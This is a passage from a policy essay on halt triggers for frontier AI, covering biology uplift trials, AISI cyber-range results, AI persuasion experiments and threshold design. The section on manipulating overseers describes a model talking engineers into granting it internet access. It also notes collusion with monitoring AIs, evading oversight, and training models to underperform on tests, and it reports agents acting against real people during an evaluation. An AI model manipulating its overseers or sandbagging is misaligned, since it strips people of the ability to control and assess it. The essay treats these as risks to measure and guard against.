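Righetti later helped to run a trial based on part of this idea. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the software that blocks dangerous requests switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and nobody taught the participants how to do them.

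Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The uplift, which is the ratio of these rates, was 0.79, which would mean that AI made success slightly less likely. But with only nine successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

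Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 500 participants to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

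Results on parts of the work were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, where 1 means no effect. The 95 percent interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, though the estimated probability that AI helped at least a little was 85.5 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It still makes a very large effect from those AI models unlikely, at least for beginners like these.

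The trial was also easier than Righetti's proposal in some respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did each task separately. An attacker would have to get access to a laboratory, obtain materials, and combine the tasks into one project. AI might help with some of these steps more than it did with the laboratory work.

### From the models of 2025 to those of 2026

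The trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and its results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The results show what beginners achieved with the models of summer 2025 and give later researchers a baseline, but they don't measure how much the models of 2026 would help. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of those newer models.

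*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives some reason to expect a larger effect. It reanalysed participants' notebooks and conversations for one task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the trial's original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that just 29 followed a plan that could have worked, which means a success rate of 41 percent among them. The models had often given wrong advice and responded badly to poorly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most important mistakes.

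If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Some obstacles may also remain however good the advice is. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that such obstacles offer little protection, since the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills.

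The trial is even less informative about the higher thresholds, which mainly concern experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and arrives first. This is plausible because an expert needs less help to become dangerous. In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit whole teams, decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved, and keep the results from becoming dangerous.

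He would run a large trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He now thinks a future uplift of about 15 percentage points, which would more than triple the 6.6 percent baseline success rate, would help governments decide what to do. But he would wait for trial results only if a release could be reversed or its safeguards tightened afterwards, so he would not wait for them when a model's weights are to be published.

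### Safeguards instead of halts

Developers have acted without this kind of proof. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* judged the precautionary protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 largely justified. The available tests made it plausible that amateurs could make a weapon with AI, though they were not strong evidence of it.

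A year later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and added protections against both kinds of weapon anyway. The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests adding levels between the two so that outsiders can follow such decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

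A model's test results can depend heavily on its safeguards. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but fewer refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it answered 78.3 percent of the questions correctly on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with 63.3 percent for Astra. A trigger set at 70 percent would have stopped GPT-Rosalind-6 but not Astra, despite their identical weights. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On that measure, GPT-Rosalind-6 reached 85 percent, above the company's indicative threshold of 80 percent for a High rating.

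OpenAI classified the model as High in biology and limited access to organisations it had approved. No OpenAI model had reached Critical in biology by then, so its promise to halt did not apply. Anthropic's policy has let it pause whenever it sees fit, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April, but its biological findings have led to safeguards. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 because of concerns about containment and alignment. Britain has responded by setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

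Safeguards are a reasonable response to the lower thresholds, which concern beginners, but a government's own weapons laboratory is harder to exclude. Enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis reports that Anthropic had received questions about pathogens that appeared to come from foreign state laboratories. If they did, governments that all fear terrorists may still not all be willing to give up the capability themselves.

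A halt to frontier training could also miss the systems that matter most for biological risk. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford quoted in the same summary, thinks that chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on this risk so far, but that models built for biology could change this. In August, Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that such models had helped design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Specialised models can be relatively small, so a compute threshold for frontier systems might not cover them. The Beijing line applies to any AI system, so a specialised model could cross it even if no frontier model had. A halt limited to frontier training would not stop that model's developer from building the next version.

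## Offensive cyber capability

Researchers who test whether a model can help with a weapon have to use harmless substitutes. They can test hacking more directly, by building a private computer network, running ordinary business software on it and telling a model to break in. They can see whether the model takes control, then reset the network and try again. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, but once AISI has built a network, a model can attack it for a few hundred dollars.

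Offensive cyber capability is also the trigger closest to being met. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber ability. It was the first OpenAI model to reach a level at which the company had promised to halt development.

### Harm or difficulty

The cyberattack line in the Beijing statement depends on how much harm an attack does, while OpenAI's thresholds depend mostly on how difficult the attack is. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model at the High level can either create working attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The Critical level requires a model to be much more capable and to work without human help.

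| Threshold | What crosses it | Must the AI act alone? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Ability to carry out attacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Yes | Developers must show that their systems will not cross it |
| Global Call example | Agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Not stated | No "uncontrolled release" |
| OpenAI, High | Zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningful help with complex intrusions | No | Safeguards before release |
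| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day attacks of every severity on many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | Yes | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

A model that could empty the bank account of a poorly protected dental practice might cross the Beijing line, because the loss would be serious for the practice, but it would fall far below OpenAI's Critical level. A model that found unknown flaws in dozens of hardened systems could reach the Critical level in a test without causing any financial loss. OpenAI's wording is easier to test, because testers using a private network would have to guess how much money the same attack would cost its victims outside. But OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how secure a "hardened" one must be.

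The Beijing line also does not cover AI that helps a criminal gang work ten times faster, as long as the gang stays in charge. The Global Call's example concerns only release, so it would still allow a developer to train an agent that can shut down a power grid and offer it to approved customers.

Experts at the London workshop in December 2025 considered the autonomous discovery and use of zero-days an unacceptable risk, according to The Future Society. However, the cyber red lines they discussed concerned secret communication between AI systems and access to sensitive data, and none set a limit on hacking ability.

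### The 32-step attack

AISI's older tests are single puzzles in which a model must break into one system and retrieve hidden text. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI later used it to test Kimi K3.

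In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference from the earlier version could be chance. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before, so this is better evidence of improvement. A treaty that required only one test of each model would have missed the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so two companies now had models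 that could do it.

A model's success rate on a long attack can rise suddenly because small improvements at each step multiply. If a single failure ended a 32-step attack, a model with a 96 percent chance of completing each step would finish the attack 27 percent of the time. At 98.4 percent per step, it would finish about 60 percent of the time. A government watching only for completed attacks might see a long run of failures and then a model that often succeeds.

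The Last Ones had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. On a broad reading of the Beijing line, this capability crossed it in April, because such an attack could ruin a small business.

### Doubling times

AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks, in expert working time, that models can complete with an 80 percent success rate, much as METR does for software. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure for leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Two years of growth from 16 minutes would give about two hours at the slower rate and nine hours at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

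The estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar rate. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

The bigger difficulty is that AISI, like METR, is running out of hard tasks. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not measure how much more it could do.

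The result also depends on how many tokens (short fragments of text) a model may read and write. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a figure. A trigger based on task length would therefore have to fix the token limit as well, or a developer could keep a model below the threshold by allowing it too few tokens.

At the end of November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on AISI's research when he called for an international agreement to keep people in control of AI, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He proposed four guardrails, including openness about risks and independent checks on developers, but none of them is a cyber threshold or a halt.

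### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger security than The Last Ones. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way to take it over. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

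The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer. A trigger based on Zero Energy would have given no early warning, because Sol scored zero and its successor succeeded on every attempt.

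The test conditions limit what can be concluded from the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, which also lacked the cloud services that most companies use. A setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended, so they began as if they had already broken in, though without login details. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

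The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better tools or a human guide might improve them. Part of OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model would help a human attacker, which AISI did not measure.

More realistic tests can be dangerous. In August, AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. If a halt depended on such tests, states might have to decide what to do about new models while their main tester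 was unable to test them.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

Under OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. In the 2025 version, the rule for the Critical level applies even to models OpenAI never plans to release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group assesses the safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI can therefore end a halt by deciding that its safeguards are good enough.

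The framework was first tested at this level on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company continued internal work with the model only where it met stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the weights, and paused the rest.

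On 18 August, the company reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other tasks were waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the early findings about Astra, so it is unclear how much of it the threshold alone caused. The new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models needed to run.

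OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Outside testers also saw a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, but AISI's later results on Zero Energy also suggest a large improvement. Given only a goal, Astra devised new techniques against a hardened target. This is close to part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, although the setup error means the attack was not truly end-to-end.

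OpenAI's large run had resumed four days before the company declared the level reached, so the halt was largely over by then. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations. The public version will not write even demonstration attacks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. In tests designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI relies on separate software and monitoring to catch the rest.

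The release came only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on 7 August, when it knew only that it could not show the model was below the threshold. A treaty that required a formal finding would have started its halt on 1 September, two days before customers began receiving the model. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, OpenAI's competitors would also have had to stop.

### Defenders need the same skill

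Finding a weakness helps defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, and AISI thinks AI could bring "game-changing improvements in defence". A halt would deny defenders the next model. Even without a halt, OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a flagged task will stop if the customer is using the model through its programming interface.

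Supporters of a halt can reply that defenders would keep the models they already have, and that many organisations need to fix known weaknesses more than they need to find new ones. A more capable model would not replace a hospital's old equipment, for example. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to an NCSC report described in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC also found that the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 exploited no new weaknesses, although AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent.

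Suppose a software company can repair 50 flaws a month. The best current model finds 200, and the company repairs them in four months. A new model then finds 400 more, which will take eight months to repair, but an open-weight model with the same ability appears after four to seven months. Criminals could then use it to find the 50 to 200 flaws still unrepaired. If states had halted training after the first model, nobody would have had the model that found the other 400.

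The answer changes if the new model also speeds up repairs. At 100 repairs a month, the company would fix all 400 flaws in four months, just as the earliest open-weight copies appeared. Under a halt, those flaws would remain for anyone who secretly trained a better model. The answer therefore depends largely on whether new models speed up repairs as much as the search for flaws, and on whether every country observes the halt, including those whose intelligence services want such tools.

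A halt could also erase defenders' head start if it left open-weight developers free to catch up. According to Fakti.bg, AISI thinks open-weight models may in 2027 match the ability seen in Zero Energy. Criminals and defenders would then have similar tools, and neither side would get a better model.

If misuse is the only concern, giving defenders a new model several months before everyone else is probably better than halting its training. The case for a halt is strongest when a developer cannot show that it can contain a model that might attack on its own initiative.

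## Persuasion and manipulation

People who study loss of control worry that a model that cannot hack its way out of a test environment might still talk an employee into letting it out. Others worry more about elections, or about chatbots that children come to depend on. These concerns call for different rules, which helps explain why persuasion appears on only some lists of red lines.

### Lists with and without persuasion

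None of the five red lines in IDAIS's Beijing statement mentions persuasion. The one on deception comes closest, but a model that used true statements to persuade a regulator to relax a rule would not cross it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns of "large-scale manipulation of individuals including children", and one of its ten examples is superhuman mass persuasion. Campaigners tend to treat manipulation as a human rights and child protection issue. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), published just before the UN dialogue in Geneva, calls for red lines to protect human agency. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety first, and at greater length than any other risk.

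OpenAI once came close to making persuasion a halt trigger for its own models. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated persuasive ability on four levels:

- **Low:** about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** about as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define.
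- **Critical:** able to get almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest".

OpenAI's framework barred it from further developing a model that was still at the Critical level after safeguards. That rule lasted 16 months, until April 2025, when OpenAI limited the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. The most likely are severity and immediacy, because it is hard to show that propaganda caused a particular death, and propaganda usually works slowly.

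OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will address persuasion through restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, but acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the 2025 framework no longer included persuasion even as a research category. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the old framework, because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

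In 2023 the old category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). The 2025 framework still covers both in its research categories, with deception under "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy".

European rules have also brought manipulation back into consideration. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that these providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and with Californian law, therefore lists harmful manipulation. It sets three tiers of ability for cyberattacks and three for weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI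 calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A trigger for halting training could not rely on such monitoring.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but marks it "exploratory". A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google would then need adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before developing it further. Google also advises against security measures that would substantially slow innovation, because this kind of harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI and Google may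 therefore disagree less than their lists suggest, since neither treats persuasion as a reason to stop training.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, AI models and people tried to persuade a total of 6,923 participants.

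In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control |
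|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the topics; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Practised against the AI and studied its answers | 9.7 points |
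| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The people had financial reasons to try hard, since the canvassers earned £140 an hour and the best-performing debaters, canvassers and tournament players won up to £1,000. Even so, no individual member of the public, tournament player or debater had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the person's group.

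The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

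In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

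### Why persuasion might justify a halt

Most other safeguards depend on somebody's judgment. Engineers decide whether an alert is serious, managers approve training runs, and officials would have to decide whether a model had reached a trigger. A model that could reliably persuade these people could weaken all of those safeguards without breaking into anything. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it.

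The same ability could affect elections. Suppose one voter in twenty has such a conversation with a campaign's AI, and each point of extra agreement changes one vote in a hundred among those voters. An effect of 13 points the day before the election would then change about six votes in every thousand cast. If the conversations took place ten months earlier and the effect had fallen to 1.9 points, they would change about one in every thousand. Either shift could decide a very close race, though agreement with a policy may not translate into votes at this rate.

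Release limits may also work less well against persuasion than against other kinds of misuse, because the developer itself might misuse the model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If only one company had the most persuasive model, a release limit would leave the company with that power. A halt would at least keep it from training an even more persuasive model.

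### Objections to a general trigger

Persuasion is lawful and a routine part of what teachers, doctors, charities and election candidates do. In the political experiments, the AI models persuaded people mostly by supplying information, which is usually considered the most respectable method. A limit on persuasive ability could therefore apply to a model that explains vaccines well. Negotiators could prohibit manipulation instead, but they would need a way to distinguish it from persuasion, and a test that measures only how far opinions move cannot do that.

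It is also unclear where to set the limit, because there is no obvious level between outperforming experts and persuading almost anyone at which persuasion becomes dangerous. By May 2026, when the last experiment ended, AI models could be more persuasive than both ordinary people and experts in text conversations. If a treaty had used either comparison as its trigger, a halt would already be due, even though nobody has shown that these models caused a catastrophe by persuading people. OpenAI's old Critical level still seems far off. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is not a serious sacrifice, and about half of the participants who opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking to an AI.

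Effects outside the laboratory may be smaller. The participants were paid, and few voters would spend 14 minutes typing to a campaign's chatbot. Voters would also hear from the other side, which might use an equally persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people have limited attention and existing opinions, and that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

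Governments would probably disagree about what counts as manipulation. One might call a foreign chatbot's criticism of its leaders manipulation while describing its own messages as public information. Google's threshold applies only in "identified high stakes contexts", and in a treaty each government would want to decide which contexts those are. Wagman doubts that the United States and China will soon agree on censorship, and a shared rule on political persuasion would require agreement on much the same questions.

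### Manipulation of a model's own overseers

A trigger could instead apply only to models that can talk their own overseers into unsafe decisions. This would avoid most of the political difficulty, because no government has an obvious interest in letting a model mislead the people who test it. It would also cover cases that the Beijing deception line leaves out, such as a model that doesn't lie about its abilities but persuades an engineer to give it internet access.

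Overseers can be right to change their minds, such as when a model points out a real mistake in a safety test. Testers would therefore have to count wrong decisions instead of changed opinions. They could give 200 trained reviewers a request that breaks a known safety rule. Half would decide from the documents alone, and the other half would also discuss the request with the model, which would be told to win approval. If 5 reviewers in the first group and 30 in the second approved it, the model would have caused about 25 wrong decisions. The test should also include safe requests, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look impossible to manipulate.

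Political persuasion has no comparable measure, since there is usually no correct opinion to test against. The fading of the effect also matters less with an overseer, who has to be wrong only long enough to approve a request, than with a voter, who has to stay persuaded until election day.

The experiments so far are weak evidence about how trained safety staff would behave. Safety staff know they are dealing with an AI, can check its claims, and can ask a colleague. But they may trust a model that has given them good advice for months, whereas participants in the experiments were talking to strangers.

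A test that instructs a model to influence people shows only whether it can. Google DeepMind (2026) also measures propensity, which is whether a model tries to influence people without being told to. It randomly assigns participants to a model explicitly steered towards influencing them, a model without explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI. Testers could use the same design to find out whether a model tries to sway safety reviewers without such instructions.

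Existing company rules only partly cover this danger. OpenAI's "Undermining Safeguards" category includes deception, sabotage and collusion with the AI systems that monitor a model. If OpenAI finds such an ability in a model already rated High or Critical in another area, its safeguards must withstand that ability, but the finding does not itself require a halt. Google has a separate level for models that might significantly undermine human control by evading basic oversight. Neither company specifies how many wrong decisions a model would have to cause.

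A developer can reduce the risk without stopping training by limiting how much and how quickly a model writes to its overseers. In the experiments, these limits removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters but left it as persuasive as they were. The developer could also require approval from a second reviewer who never talks to the model. If 30 percent of reviewers who talk to the model and 5 percent of those who don't would wrongly approve a request, a pair with one of each would both approve it 1.5 percent of the time, assuming their mistakes were independent.

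The second reviewer may still depend on code, test results or summaries that the model produced, so both reviewers may make the same mistakes. A halt would be easier to justify if wrong approvals remained common even when reviewers used evidence the model had not produced. If such evidence and a second signature prevented most wrong approvals, states could require both and let training continue.

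## Vague red lines and measurable thresholds

The Beijing red lines refer to a system increasing its power "unduly" or helping "substantially" with a weapon. An inspector would find either much harder to check than whether a second reviewer signed off on a request. Campaigners mostly use broad wording like this, while AI companies write thresholds that are closer to something a tester could apply. A halt trigger needs both the support that broad wording attracts and enough precision for somebody to apply it, which is difficult to achieve in one sentence.

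### What broad wording buys

The organisations that signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Z.ai, the Chinese AI company. Signatories this different could hardly have agreed on a list of specific lines. The call leaves governments to define all the lines, so Z.ai did not break a promise when it published GLM-5.2, despite that model's lack of refusals.

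The campaign's organisers report that they held six workshops in five countries and that the same six dangers came up independently in each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is some evidence, though from the organisers themselves, that experts agree on the main dangers. They would still have to agree on thresholds, such as how good a model must be at cyberattacks to trigger an international halt to training.

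Broad wording also covers cases that nobody foresaw. A rule against breaking into computers applies to techniques that don't exist yet, which a rule based on a particular test would miss unless the testers had thought of them. Some harms may never be cleanly measurable. According to The Future Society, several participants at the London workshop feared that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" could leave slow psychological harms unaddressed forever, because these harms vary between people and often appear late.

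Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum wanted red lines to be measurable and stable over time, but these aims conflict. A rule against breaking into computer systems will still make sense in fifty years, but it leaves unclear whether a model that guesses a default password has broken in. Using a score on a particular hacking test as the threshold avoids this ambiguity, though reaching that score may be trivial in two years. Russell and his co-authors conceded that some of their nine examples fall short, since countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

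In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call the Beijing lines "somewhat ad hoc" because the signatories offered no theory to explain why these five belong on the list. They would instead assess a harm by the share of humanity it affects, how badly it affects them, and how long recovery takes. An existential risk is at the maximum on all three scales. Negotiators could use this framework to decide whether a new danger belongs on the list. It would not help a tester decide when to stop a training run, because the scales measure the effects of a catastrophe rather than anything the tester can measure in a model.

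### What measurement costs

Any number will look arbitrary, but it can still be useful as a limit. Participants at the London workshop pointed out that self-improvement is continuous and has already begun, so people will contest whatever limit states choose. Yet the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years could just as well have been set at 5,000 or 20,000, and operators would still know what they had to show. The harder problem is that each government will prefer a number that its rival's models reach first.

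Numbers also go out of date. PauseAI's proposal covers models with capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4", according to Scholefield and colleagues, and by now that includes every frontier model. Scholefield and colleagues also cite proposals to revise compute thresholds at least once a year or even every couple of months. States rarely renegotiate treaties that often, so it makes sense to keep the numbers out of the main text. The EU AI Act, for example, leaves the revision of its compute threshold to the EU's AI Office. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly has a general ban in the treaty and an annex that lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor.

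Developers can also manipulate their scores on a published test. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but under a halt trigger they would want low ones. A developer could remove the material that the test draws on, or train the model to do badly on its tasks. Moonshot's removal of cyber-related data, for example, would have taken its model below an 85 percent trigger on the company's hacking benchmark. An inspector would have to find out whether the model had lost the ability or only scored lower on the test. Secret tests would help, but a government may refuse to halt its companies' training over a test it isn't allowed to see.

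Perplexity is the most exact measure proposed, but it is also the furthest from any particular harm. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using it as a common measure. Mint's *Explained* quotes his proposal that developers commit to limits based partly on perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". He expects surprising new abilities to come mainly from better prediction, so limiting perplexity would not require guessing which ability will turn out to be dangerous.

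Pachocki acknowledges a difficulty that would affect where states put the limits. Perplexity is calculated from a model's average prediction error, or loss:

perplexity = e^loss

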